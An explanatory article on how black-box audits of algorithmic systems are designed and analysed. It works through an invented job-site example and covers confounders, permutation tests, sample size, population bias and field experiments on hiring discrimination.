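# Black-box audits of algorithmic systems: how they are done, where they go wrong and what they can show

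## What a black-box audit is and the steps it takes

A black-box audit studies an algorithmic system from the outside, without access to its code or training data. The auditor relates the system's inputs to its outputs and judges the result against a stated criterion, such as that a hiring tool should treat women and men alike. Researchers, journalists and regulators use the method on search engines, video feeds, advertising systems, face-analysis software, criminal risk scores and chatbots. The company or authority that runs the system, called the operator, often takes no part.

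Black-box audits descend from field experiments that social scientists used to expose discrimination, typically by sending employers pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's apparent origin or sex. Christian Sandvig and colleagues applied the idea to online platforms in 2014. For the systematic review *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) screened about 500 papers and found 62 audits of public-facing systems. Of these, 29 looked for distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets, and 21 looked for discrimination. The EU's Digital Services Act has since added a reason to audit by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks that their systems pose to society and to undergo an independent audit every year (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025, *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search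 engines?*). *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) still describes the method for assessing these risks as underspecified.

### Code reviews, internal audits and software tests

In a code review, or code audit, researchers obtain the source code and read it. In principle, no other method gives a fuller understanding of a system. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, a working paper from the German research institute WIK, give several reasons why it often falls short of this. Platforms run on large bodies of code whose behaviour is hard to predict from reading. Programmers also rarely write misconduct in as an instruction; it is more likely to emerge when the code processes data and people use it. Where a system has learned its rules from past decisions, the code contains the learning procedure but little information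 about the rules.

An internal audit is one that the operator carries out itself, usually during development. A framework that Raji and colleagues published in 2020 covers scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection, and it depends on access that outsiders seldom have. The word "internal" can mislead, because an auditor can have that access and still be independent of the operator, as the yearly auditors under the Digital Services Act are. Panigutti and colleagues note that the literature uses "internal" and "external" for the auditor's level of access, and "first-party" to "third-party" for the auditor's independence from the operator.

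Software testers also use the term "black-box testing" for any test that ignores the code, even if they could read it. They work from a specification that defines what the program should do. An outsider who examines a hiring tool has no such document, and a requirement like "make no discriminatory decisions" is too vague to test. An audit also involves more than testing. The international auditing standard ISO 19011 defines it as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and evaluating it against criteria. Tests can supply the evidence, but someone also has to choose the criteria and document the testing.

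### Four kinds of black box

Take an invented job site. Candidates post profiles, employers type in a search such as "accountant, Leeds", and the site returns a ranked list. A women's association suspects that the site ranks women lower than equally good men. What the association can find out depends on which inputs and outputs it can see or set, and here there are four possibilities:

- Only the outputs are visible. The association gets hold of ranked lists but has no view of the profiles and searches behind them. A list with few women on it could come from a biased ranking or from a pool with few women in it.
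- Some inputs are visible and open to change, while others stay hidden. The association can write profiles and type searches, but it cannot see the site's records of what each employer clicked on last month. It may find a correlation, and a hidden input may still be the cause.
- All inputs and outputs are visible. The operator lets the association submit complete profiles to the ranking model and returns a score for each.
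- The system is open to inspection but too complex for a person to follow, as with a large neural network whose parameters anyone can download. Every black-box test works here too, alongside others that look inside.

Most textbook tests assume that all the inputs are visible. That is rarely true on live platforms, so an auditor who uses one of these tests has to ask each time how hidden inputs could have affected the result.

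### The oracle problem

To call an output wrong, the auditor needs to know what the right output would have been. Software engineers call a source of this knowledge an oracle. For face-analysis software, the oracle may be a set of photographs of people whose sex the auditor knows. Decisions about people often have no oracle. For example, nobody can look up the correct rank of one accountant among eighty. This lack is known as the oracle problem.

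With an oracle the association could compare error rates. Suppose it knew which candidates really suited each post. A common requirement, which statisticians call separation, is that suitable women reach the first page of results as often as suitable men, and unsuitable women as often as unsuitable men. Write A for sex, Y = 1 for a suitable candidate and Ŷ = 1 for a place on the first page. Then separation demands

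P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = man), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

Past hiring records, the obvious stand-in for Y, can hide discrimination. If employers did not hire suitable women, the records count those women as unsuitable, and a ranking with the same bias against women passes the test.

Several tests do without an oracle. The simplest compares outcome rates and leaves the candidates' merits out of it:

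P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man).

The association needs only the ranked lists and the sex of each candidate for this test. Sex is a protected attribute here, which means the law forbids unequal treatment based on it in this setting. The test is easy to run but crude. The rates may differ because the pool is unequal, and even if they are equal, the ranking may still hold back women who are better qualified than the men around them.

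Another test changes a single attribute. The association copies a profile, changes the name from Anna to Jonas and checks whether the rank changes. If it does, at least one of the two ranks is wrong, and the association doesn't need to know which. This test is weaker when other attributes are related to the one changed. A profile for Jonas that still lists the captaincy of a women's football team describes hardly anyone, so the site's response to it is poor evidence of how it ranks real men. Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 also changing the attributes that depend on the first, using a causal graph, which is a diagram of which attributes influence which others. Drawing the graph requires knowledge of the field and some subjective judgement.

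An auditor can also state beforehand how the output should change when the input changes, which engineers call metamorphic testing. For the job site, the auditor might expect that if two profiles are otherwise identical, the one with more years of experience never ranks lower, regardless of whose it is. If a woman with eight years' experience ranks below a man with five, the ranking has failed the test, even though the association doesn't know the correct rank for either of them.

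Some auditors instead use a second system with a similar purpose as the oracle. In this method, called differential testing, they give both systems the same inputs and inspect the cases where the outputs differ. An auditor testing a job site, for example, could compare it with a rival site. If the developers of both sites made the same mistakes, however, the outputs will agree and the auditor will miss the bias.

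No real system satisfies any of these conditions exactly, so the auditor usually needs a threshold for how large a gap between women and men counts as a failure. The law seldom sets one, so the auditor has to choose it and defend the choice. Harpenau and colleagues report, from legal scholarship on European discrimination law, that no single metric and threshold suits every situation.

### Two classes of error, three kinds of validity

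An execution error is a mistake in choosing the inputs, running the test or collecting the data. An evaluation error is a mistake in cleaning, measuring, analysing or interpreting data that the auditor already has. The distinction matters mostly because evaluation errors are easier to fix, since anyone who holds the raw data can redo the analysis. An execution error often means running the whole audit again on a system that may have changed. Harpenau and colleagues, citing Metaxa and colleagues (2021), *Auditing Algorithms*, note that search rankings and personal feeds typically cannot be retrieved later, so what users saw the first time is probably gone.

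Social scientists distinguish three kinds of validity when judging whether a finding is sound. A finding has construct validity if the measure captures what the audit claims to measure. It has internal validity if the factor under test caused the difference. The usual threat to internal validity is a confounder, a factor that varies along with the one under test and could itself explain the result. A finding has external validity if it holds for real users, other places and later dates. An audit can do well on one of the three and badly on another. For example, a laboratory-like experiment with invented profiles may establish the cause of a difference beyond reasonable doubt without showing whether any real candidate has ever suffered from it.

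### The five steps

In 2020, Tobias Krafft and colleagues divided a black-box analysis into five steps: choosing the access and the form of audit, collecting the data, cleaning them, analysing them, and communicating the result. Krafft's doctoral dissertation, *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2024), presents a process model for people outside computer science, such as patient advocates, charities and regulators. Krafft developed and tried out the model in several studies, on questions such as whether Google's search results are intended as political manipulation. The same five steps apply to the association and its job site, and each involves a decision that could spoil the result.

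**Access and form of audit.** An outsider can use five audit designs, which later sections cover in turn. With matched applications, the auditor sends in pairs of applications that differ in one attribute and compares the responses. With direct queries, the auditor uses a program to query the system through its web page or programming interface and records the answers. Simulated accounts, or sock puppets, are automated and imitate users with a chosen profile or history. Advertising tools let the auditor place advertisements and see from the operator's statistics who saw them. Real users' data come from people who hand over records of what a system showed them or holds about them (data donation), or who let a browser extension collect such records.

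Most of this list comes from the typology of Sandvig and colleagues. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024), an audit of abortion videos on YouTube, lists their five types: the code audit, the noninvasive user audit, the scraping audit, the sock puppet audit and the crowdsourced audit. A noninvasive user audit relies on users' answers about their dealings with a platform, while in a crowdsourced audit the auditor hires users. Later reviewers have amended the list. Bandy left out user studies, treating them as research on human behaviour, and made the "carrier puppet" a separate category. This is a simulated user whose actions affect the real system and may also affect real people. A 2024 review by Urman and colleagues added advertising tools.

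The association chooses two designs. It will post matched pairs of invented profiles, and it will run searches from an employer's account and record where real candidates appear. Harpenau and colleagues suggest that auditors combine highly controlled strategies, which identify an effect clearly, with more realistic ones, whose results generalize better. But the site also shows every candidate a "profile strength" score, which is much easier to collect than positions in employers' search results. If the association records this score and the site doesn't use it to rank candidates, the audit will lack construct validity because it will have measured the wrong thing, even if every later step is flawless.

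**Data collection.** The association writes 100 pairs of profiles, each pair identical except for the first name. A volunteer uploads all the men's profiles on Monday and all the women's on Thursday. If the site favours profiles that have been up longer, the day of upload is a confounder. No statistical method can separate its effect from that of sex, because no woman's profile went up on Monday. Because of this execution error, the audit lacks internal validity. The volunteer could have avoided it by uploading both profiles in each pair within the same hour, in random order.

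If the volunteer using the employer's account clicks on interesting profiles between searches, the site may adapt later lists to those clicks, and the association will end up studying the volunteer's taste. Even with a careful procedure, identical profiles may appear in different places in the list by chance, so a single pair proves nothing.

**Cleaning.** Raw data contain duplicates, pages that failed to load and gaps. Suppose the site displays only the top 50 candidates for each search, and 60 of the association's 100 invented men appear in the lists, as do 30 of its 100 invented women. The others have an empty cell for rank in the spreadsheet. An assistant deletes the rows with empty cells and averages the remaining ranks, which gives 25 for both men and women. The association concludes that the site treats them alike, although men reached the list twice as often. The deleted rows showed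 this difference, and the association can correct the error as long as a copy of the raw file exists.

The association also needs to label the real candidates by sex at this stage. Not all of them state it, so the association may have to infer it from first names. Auditors of advertising systems have the same problem and often use voter records. Harpenau and colleagues warn that this can reduce statistical power if the auditor does not account for wrong guesses.

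**Analysis.** The employer's account has yielded data on 1,000 real women and 1,000 real men. On the first page of results stand 180 of the women and 240 of the men, 18 per cent against 24. Before it reports a gap of six points as the effect of sex, the association should look at who these people are. Here is the same data by length of experience:

| | Women | On first page | Men | On first page |
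|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than ten years | 400 | 120 (30%) | 700 | 210 (30%) |
| Ten years or less | 600 | 60 (10%) | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 1,000 | 240 (24%) |

Within each experience band, women and men do equally well. The whole gap arises because a larger share of the men have long experience, so presenting it as a direct response to sex would be an evaluation error.

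But the site may count only unbroken employment as experience, so that a year of parental leave resets it to zero. Experience would then be a proxy, a seemingly neutral input that carries information about a protected attribute, and an analyst who compared only candidates with equal "experience" would remove the effect the association was looking for. The right comparison depends on the audit's criterion and cannot be determined from the numbers alone. For European discrimination law, Harpenau and colleagues relay a suggestion that comparing outcome rates within groups that are alike in certain respects may provide useful first evidence, but the suggestion does not specify which respects.

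**Communication.** Suppose the matched pairs do show a clear disadvantage for women. The association tested only searches for accountants, in one city, in March, so a press release accusing the site of discriminating against women in every trade would overstate the result's external validity. If the pairs had shown no difference, the association could not have announced that the site is free of bias. A black-box audit can prove a bias but not its absence, because it tries only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

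An audit report can go out of date if the operator retrains the ranking. In *Crucial Challenges in Large-Scale Black Box Analyses*, Krafft, Reber and colleagues (2021) drew their lessons from studies that each ran once, including one on Google advertisements for unproven stem-cell therapies, and they leave open how to keep such an analysis running permanently. If a report is dated and fully describes the choices behind the audit, somebody else can at least repeat the audit.

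### What later process models add

The five steps start once the auditor knows what to look for. Metaxa and colleagues, who wrote with search engines in mind, begin earlier. Their first decision points, as Harpenau and colleagues list them, are legal and ethical considerations, the choice of a topic and the choice of an algorithm. Timing, data collection, measuring personalisation and deciding which parts of the page to record come next, followed by analysis and communication. The list has no separate step for cleaning, but it does include timing and personalisation, the two things that caused problems for the association's volunteer.

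Panigutti and colleagues depart further from Krafft's scheme and sort audits by purpose. They argue that sorting by how the auditor gets the data made sense while outsiders had hardly any access, but that the Digital Services Act opens new sources to researchers. A risk-uncovering study identifies an unknown problem, for example by following up complaints from women who never hear from employers. A reverse-engineering study would find out which entries in a profile affect the rank. An interface-design study would examine whether the site's layout makes the problem worse, for example by hiding everyone below tenth place behind a button. A risk-measuring study would measure the size of the disadvantage. For reverse engineering and risk measurement, auditors set the scope and hypothesis and then design the experiment, specifying the outcome, the factor under test, the confounders, the baseline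 and the sources of noise, all before they collect any data.

I think the hypothesis is the most useful of these additions for an auditor who has time for only one, and it also takes the least work.

 

In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) show how to turn a vague worry into a claim that data can refute. Their scenarios name the affected party, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider impact. For the job site, a scenario might be that the ranking of search results leads to fewer interview invitations for women accountants, which widens the pay gap. The auditor can then form the hypothesis that, in searches for accountants, a profile under a woman's name reaches the first page less often than the same profile under a man's name. An auditor who writes this down before collecting data has less room to try one measure after another until some gap turns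 up, which statisticians call p-hacking.

A baseline is the situation against which the auditor measures a difference. In matched pairs, each profile is the baseline for its twin. For the real candidates, the association has to find one. A first page on which women hold 30 per cent of the places is unremarkable if they make up 28 per cent of the qualified candidates, but alarming if they make up 55 per cent. Harpenau and colleagues say that choosing a baseline is often far from trivial, and much of the dispute over an audit may be about this choice.

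Their own model is the most detailed of the group. After the set-up, the auditor decides whether the audit must show a cause, whether it needs the operator's support, which general approach to take, which metrics to use and how to collect the data. The auditor then prepares for practical obstacles, analyses the data, runs robustness checks to test whether the result survives other reasonable choices, and writes the report. As robustness checks, the association could move the boundary between the experience bands from ten years to eight, or drop one occupation at a time. It could also run a placebo test, which repeats the analysis where no effect should appear. For example, it could split the men's profiles at random into two halves. If the halves differ as much as men and women did, something is wrong with the method. Harpenau and colleagues describe a real case in which Chen and Tsai (2024)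 tested whether Amazon's site recommended a product less often when Amazon itself had run out and another seller offered it. As a placebo test, they looked at what happened when an outside seller ran out.

These models rest on different kinds of evidence. Krafft tried out the dissertation's model in studies of several subjects. Panigutti and colleagues based theirs on a narrative review of the literature. Harpenau and colleagues built theirs mainly on audits in two areas, the moderation of harmful content and platforms that favour their own products, and acknowledge that it may fit other areas less well. Harpenau and colleagues also say that an auditor who cannot adequately address the obstacles, such as a confounder that cannot be held constant, should not carry out the audit, a condition that the five steps do not include.

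## What inputs and outputs can establish: noise, sample size and coverage

Two employers who type the same search into the job site at the same moment may get different lists, even if the site knows nothing about either of them. Operators test new versions on random groups of users, and some deliberately add randomness to their rankings. An auditor therefore first measures the noise floor, which is how much outputs differ between test units that received identical treatment. Only differences larger than this count as evidence.

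Suppose the association wants to know whether the site shows fewer women to employers who mostly click on men. It opens four employer accounts, leaves them idle for a week, runs the same search from all four at once and compares the first pages, which list 20 candidates each. Across the six pairs of accounts, the pages differ in two to six places. Suppose an account that has clicked on men for a week then differs from an idle one in five places. A quarter of the page has changed, but this is no evidence that the clicks had an effect, because idle accounts can differ from each other by as much. A difference of twelve places would be well outside that range and would need another explanation.

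The noise can also change over time. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, had two identical browsers reload a Chicago newspaper's page 200 times each and recorded the Google advertisements on it. Each browser received certain kinds of advertisement for a while, then others. A comparison lasting a few minutes could catch both browsers in the same phase and make the noise floor look too low. Auditors have since measured the noise in TikTok's video feed in a similar way, using pairs of identical accounts.

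### The permutation test

A permutation test on identical accounts calculates how likely random assignment alone would be to produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The association now opens eight accounts and draws lots to decide which four will click on men's profiles for a week. Afterwards all eight run the same search, and the association counts the women on each first page of results. It finds 5, 6, 7 and 8 women for the four treated accounts, and 9, 10, 10 and 11 for the four idle ones.

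If the clicks had no effect, every account would have shown the same number of women however the lots had fallen. The draw could have picked any four of the eight accounts, which gives

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

equally likely assignments. The association goes through all 70 and counts those in which the "treated" accounts show 26 women or fewer in total, as they did in reality. Only the real assignment qualifies, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the treatment does nothing, and researchers customarily stop believing in "no effect" when it falls below 0.05. If one treated account had shown nine women and one idle account eight, two of the 70 assignments would qualify and the p-value would be 0.029.

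The one-sided p-value of this audit cannot fall below 1/70, however large the effect. With six accounts, three of them treated, there are only 20 possible assignments, so the minimum would be 0.05. Guha and colleagues compared Google's advertisements across three browsers, two with the same profile and one with a changed profile. Tschantz and colleagues praise the identical pair but point out that three browsers can fill the three roles in only six ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, or about 0.17.

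The calculation is valid only if the treated accounts were drawn at random. If the volunteer from the previous section had instead treated Monday's four accounts and left Thursday's four idle, the 70 assignments would not have been equally likely.

The auditor also has to choose what to count. In an experiment by Tschantz and colleagues, five of ten browsers visited car websites, and all ten then collected the Google advertisements shown on the *Times of India* website. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times. When they counted the advertisements containing a car-related word, the p-value fell below 0.05 in 18 runs. When they used the same data but recorded only whether each browser had seen any such advertisement, the p-value never fell below 0.05. They recommend a pilot study to find a sensitive measure before the main experiment.

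### Accounts that influence one another

Accounts on one platform share its servers, its advertisers' budgets and its record of what users click, so the treatment of one account may change what another sees. Tschantz and colleagues tested this by having a browser collect advertisements alone or alongside seven other browsers. Over ten rounds, it saw 37 different advertisements when alone and 25 when running with the others. It also saw fewer with the others in three repetitions of the experiment.

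The permutation test remains valid here. If the treatment has no effect, the eight results are the same whichever accounts received it, even if the accounts crowd one another out, and all 70 assignments stay equally likely. But tests that assume independent observations can give far too many false alarms. Tschantz and colleagues repeated the car experiment without sending any browser to the car sites, so there was no effect to find. Each permutation measure gave one false alarm in 20 tests, about what is expected at the 5 per cent level. The chi-squared test, a standard way to compare counts, gave 12. It treated each of the several hundred advertisements in a run as a separate observation, although they came from only ten browsers.

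Influence between accounts makes the permutation test's result harder to interpret. If the site learns from the treated accounts' clicks to rank men higher for every employer, the idle accounts will also show fewer women. The two groups then look alike, and the test misses a real effect. If the groups do differ, the auditor can conclude that the clicks changed something, but the gap between the groups may not equal the effect on a single employer.

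### Sample size and clustering

Small gaps take a lot of data to detect. Suppose 12 per cent of suitable men and 10 per cent of suitable women reach the first page. The number of cases the association needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists (the power). With p₁ = 0.12 and p₂ = 0.10, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 women and 3,800 men. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, telling 10 per cent from 20 takes only about 200 in each group. An association that collected 200 of each would miss the two-point gap about nine times in ten.

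This calculation assumes independent cases. Results from one account tend to resemble each other, and statisticians describe the resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, the share of all variation that comes from differences between accounts. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, gives the usual correction, the design effect. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as

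1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of observations per cluster. If the association collects 10,000 results from 100 accounts, m is 100. With ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 10.9, and the 10,000 results carry as much information as 917 independent ones. An analyst who overlooks this reports a margin of error less than a third as wide as it should be.

Further searches from the same 100 accounts hardly help, since the equivalent number of independent results cannot exceed 1,000. Spreading the 10,000 results over 1,000 accounts lowers the design effect to 1.9 and raises that number to about 5,300. If accounts are expensive, the association can estimate ρ in a pilot and use it to decide how many searches to run from each account.

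A new analysis can correct for clustering that the auditor overlooked, but it cannot supply accounts that the auditor never opened.

### Several tests at once

The association may want to test 20 occupations instead of one. If the site treats women and men alike in all of them, and the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 per cent level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

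If a press release then reported the one occupation with a "significant" gap, that gap would probably be due to chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. The design with eight accounts cannot meet that threshold, since its smallest possible p-value is 0.014. Twelve accounts, six of them treated, allow 924 assignments and a smallest p-value of about 0.001. Auditors therefore have to settle the number of questions before they open the accounts.

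Repeated audits make false alarms harder to control. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that reusing data from one audit to the next invalidates the usual statistical guarantees, and that collecting fresh data for each audit does not by itself control the overall rate of false alarms. The auditor may not know in advance how many tests there will be, because the result of one often prompts the next.

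### Which inputs to try

Even a simple search form has more combinations than an auditor can try. If employers choose among three levels of experience, three cities and three types of contract, there are 27 possible searches. Pairwise testing covers every combination of any two values and needs only nine:

| | Leeds | York | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | full-time | part-time | temporary |
| Mid-career | part-time | temporary | full-time |
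| Senior | temporary | full-time | part-time |

Each cell is one search. The top row would reveal a disadvantage to women that arises whenever an employer wants part-time staff in York. None of the nine searches would reveal one that arises only for senior part-time staff in York, because that combination is among the 18 left out.

Software testers also search for failures actively. In fuzz testing, the association would start with a random profile, make a copy with a different sex and compare the two scores. It would then change both profiles slightly, keep the changes that widen the gap and repeat. The system must answer many queries quickly, and the auditor has to see each answer before choosing the next input.

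Neither pairwise testing nor fuzz testing shows how often a failure occurs. Pairwise testing gives a rare combination of inputs the same weight as a common one, and fuzz testing is designed to find the worst cases. To estimate a rate, the auditor needs a random sample from the population of interest, or at least needs to know how the sample differs from that population.

### What zero failures mean

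Suppose the operator lets the association submit profiles directly to the ranking model, which always returns the same score for the same profile. A failure is a pair of profiles, identical except for the name, whose scores differ by more than five points. The association draws 3,000 pairs at random and finds no failures.

If a share p of all pairs fail, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 draws is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/3,000, so the association can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of pairs fail. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same calculation, the rule of three, for drug trials in which no patient suffered a suspected side effect, and warns that zero cases do not show that the drug is harmless. On a site that scores ten million profiles, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still affect 10,000 people.

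To rule out failures altogether, the association would have to try every pair. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) contains a short proof for any system that answers each of N possible inputs with "pass" or "fail". As long as one input remains untried, a system that fails only on that input has given exactly the same answers as a system that never fails, and the auditor cannot tell them apart. If w inputs fail and the auditor tries B of them at random, without repeats, the chance of missing every failure is

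C(N − w, B) / C(N, B),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10,000 possible pairs and 3,000 queries, the association misses a single failing pair 70 per cent of the time, but misses all of ten failing pairs only about 3 per cent of the time.

One failing pair, on the other hand, is enough to refute the claim that the model always treats such twins alike, so proving bias takes less evidence than proving its absence. On a live platform, even the proof of bias is statistical, because the auditor cannot reset the site to its earlier state between two queries. A site that ignored the name might still have given two different answers for some hidden reason. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no black-box method can exclude this with certainty. With random assignment and many accounts, however, a site that ignored the name would be unlikely to produce a large difference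 between the groups, and the p-value measures how unlikely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be.

### The population behind the queries

The limit of 0.1 per cent holds only for the population from which the association drew its pairs. A measured gap between women and men also depends on the population, even if the system never changes. The six-point gap in the earlier table arose only because 70 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women had long experience. If the association tests the same ranking on a population in which half of each sex has long experience, the gap disappears. If 80 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women have long experience, the gap doubles to 12 points.

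*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) calls this population bias. It proves that the error can be as large as the statistical distance between the auditor's population and the operator's, which is the largest difference between the two populations in any subgroup's share. The paper tests this on real data with a model trained on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The true gap between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions was 0.01. An auditor who used the population of another US state was off by about 0.13 on average. With 0.2 as the largest acceptable gap, an auditor using data from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah would have reached the wrong verdict.

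A larger sample from the wrong state would make the estimate more precise without correcting its error. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the operator run its model on its own data and give the auditor either the results with noise added for privacy or synthetic records that imitate them. The data then come from the right population, but the auditor no longer queries the model and has to trust that the operator's records are genuine.

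### How many queries an audit needs

Auditors can save queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for language models that score texts. The method trains two stand-in models that agree with the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between two groups and one with the smallest. The auditor then queries the texts on which the two models disagree most, because those answers narrow the range of possible gaps fastest.

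The researchers tried the method on a hate-speech classifier in which they had planted a strong bias. They measured how reliably it ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, and how much this differed between comments about different groups. The method needed 144 queries on average to estimate the difference to within 0.02, while stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group, needed 5,956. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model used to infer people's professions from their biographies, the method needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. With a looser tolerance of 0.05, these numbers fell to 148 and 212, but results for stratified sampling varied so much between runs that the method's advantage at this tolerance is uncertain. The method needs a pool of texts with known groups and correct labels, so it does not solve the oracle problem.

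When answers are noisy, an auditor needs to repeat queries, however well they are chosen. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a minimum number of queries that depends on the noise, the size of the effect and the tolerated error. This minimum applies even if the auditor chooses each query based on the previous answers.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, derive lower and upper limits on the number of queries needed to compare outcome rates across several groups. Reconstructing the whole model before calculating the gap takes more information than the question requires, so their limits depend on how complicated the comparison between groups can be. Roughly, the auditor needs more queries when a model could change more of the comparisons between members of different groups one at a time, without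 changing the others. The method draws its queries from a pool that represents the real population, so it does not correct population bias.

Such savings also depend on the model staying the same. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) studies a company that may change its model after the audit as long as the audited answers remain correct. It cites an earlier proof that no strategy beats uniform random sampling in this setting when the model is sufficiently flexible.

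### Non-significant results and the burden of proof

Suppose the association compares 500 women with 500 men and finds 18 per cent of the women and 21 per cent of the men on the first page. The three-point gap is not significant at the 5 per cent level, but this would not support a claim by the operator that the site treats the sexes equally. A non-significant result can mean that there is no gap or that the sample was too small to detect one. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a guide for biologists, explains that an ordinary p-value can count against the assumption of no effect but never in its favour.

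A confidence interval is more informative. The 90 per cent interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the data are compatible with equality and also with a considerable disadvantage for women. To support the claim that any gap is negligible, the operator can use an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the procedure. The analyst first fixes the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out differences of that size or more. If that difference is five points, 500 candidates of each sex are too few, because the interval extends to seven. With 5,000 of each and the same percentages, the interval would run from 1.7 to 4.3. The operator could then show that the gap is smaller than five points, but the data would also rule out equality.

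Cen and Alur connect this choice of test with the law. They write the audit's criterion as a function g of the system f, so that f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For the job site, g is the size of the gap minus the five points allowed. The auditor can start from either of two presumptions:

- Under a presumption of compliance, the site passes unless the data show a gap above five points. The auditor bears the burden of proof.
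- Under a presumption of non-compliance, the site fails unless the data show a gap of at most five points. The operator bears the burden of proof, and an equivalence test is one way to discharge it.

With 500 candidates of each sex, the same site with the same data passes if it is presumed compliant and fails if it has to prove compliance. The presumption also affects how much data there will be, because an operator gains from handing over more only if it has to prove compliance.

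Cen and Alur illustrate this with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. They say the law calls for "statistically significant" audits without specifying what the test should presume. If it presumes compliance and the tool is unbiased, no amount of data from the employer will produce a significant result. They argue that the presumption should depend on who ought to bear the burden of proof in each case, and that the operator may have to bear it where outsiders could hardly gather enough evidence themselves.

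## Matched applications: field experiments on discrimination

Algorithm audits take their name from audit studies, the term social scientists use for their field experiments on discrimination. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace these studies to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic organisations worked with researchers to document race relations. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large audits in which people asked about homes in person. These audits found discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country, and the results influenced federal policy.

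To study hiring, researchers matched pairs of testers, one white and one from a minority, on height, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, and trained them for several days to interview alike. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) describe the weaknesses of this method in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* Training cannot remove every difference between two people. The testers also know the purpose of the study (in one project, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination), and a tester who expects rejection may behave in a way that makes it more likely. Because testers are expensive, a study has few pairs, and a single badly matched pair can drive the result. Reanalyzing the data can hardly correct such errors in execution.

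### Written applications

In a correspondence study, the applicants are fictitious. The researcher assigns names to résumés at random, so the same résumé sometimes goes out under one kind of name and sometimes under another.

Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and similar jobs in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They sent most employers two stronger and two weaker résumés. At each quality level, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white one, such as Emily Walsh. The researchers took the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not recognise them as Black names, although both were far more common among Black babies.

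Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the 2,435 applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of the 2,435 with Black names. The gap of 3.2 percentage points equalled the gain from about eight extra years of work experience. Applicants with white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black names, so those with Black names received a third fewer. Vecchione and colleagues wrongly report that Black applicants were about 50 per cent less likely to hear back, which would put their callback rate at 4.8 per cent.

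A single set of applications provides little evidence about a particular employer. In 83 per cent of cases the employer called nobody. About 8.4 per cent of employers favoured the white applicants and 3.5 per cent the Black ones, and some in each group may have done so by chance. The experiment therefore establishes a gap in the labour market without identifying who is responsible. Vecchione and colleagues quote two critics who used the phrase "villainy without villains" for studies that send each employer only one application, but it fits almost as well here.

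### Differences between employers

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, set out to identify individual companies that discriminate. They chose 108 large employers and aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each, with every job in a different county. They planned to send four pairs of applications to each job, with one Black and one white name per pair. Some vacancies closed early and some companies dropped out of certain rounds, so they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names.

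With about 770 applications per company, the measured gaps would differ by chance even if all the companies behaved alike. Kline and colleagues estimated this sampling error and removed it. The gap still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between companies, nearly as much as the average gap of 2.1. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. For sex, the standard deviation was 2.7 points, but the average gap was close to zero and hid this discrimination, because some companies favoured men and others women.

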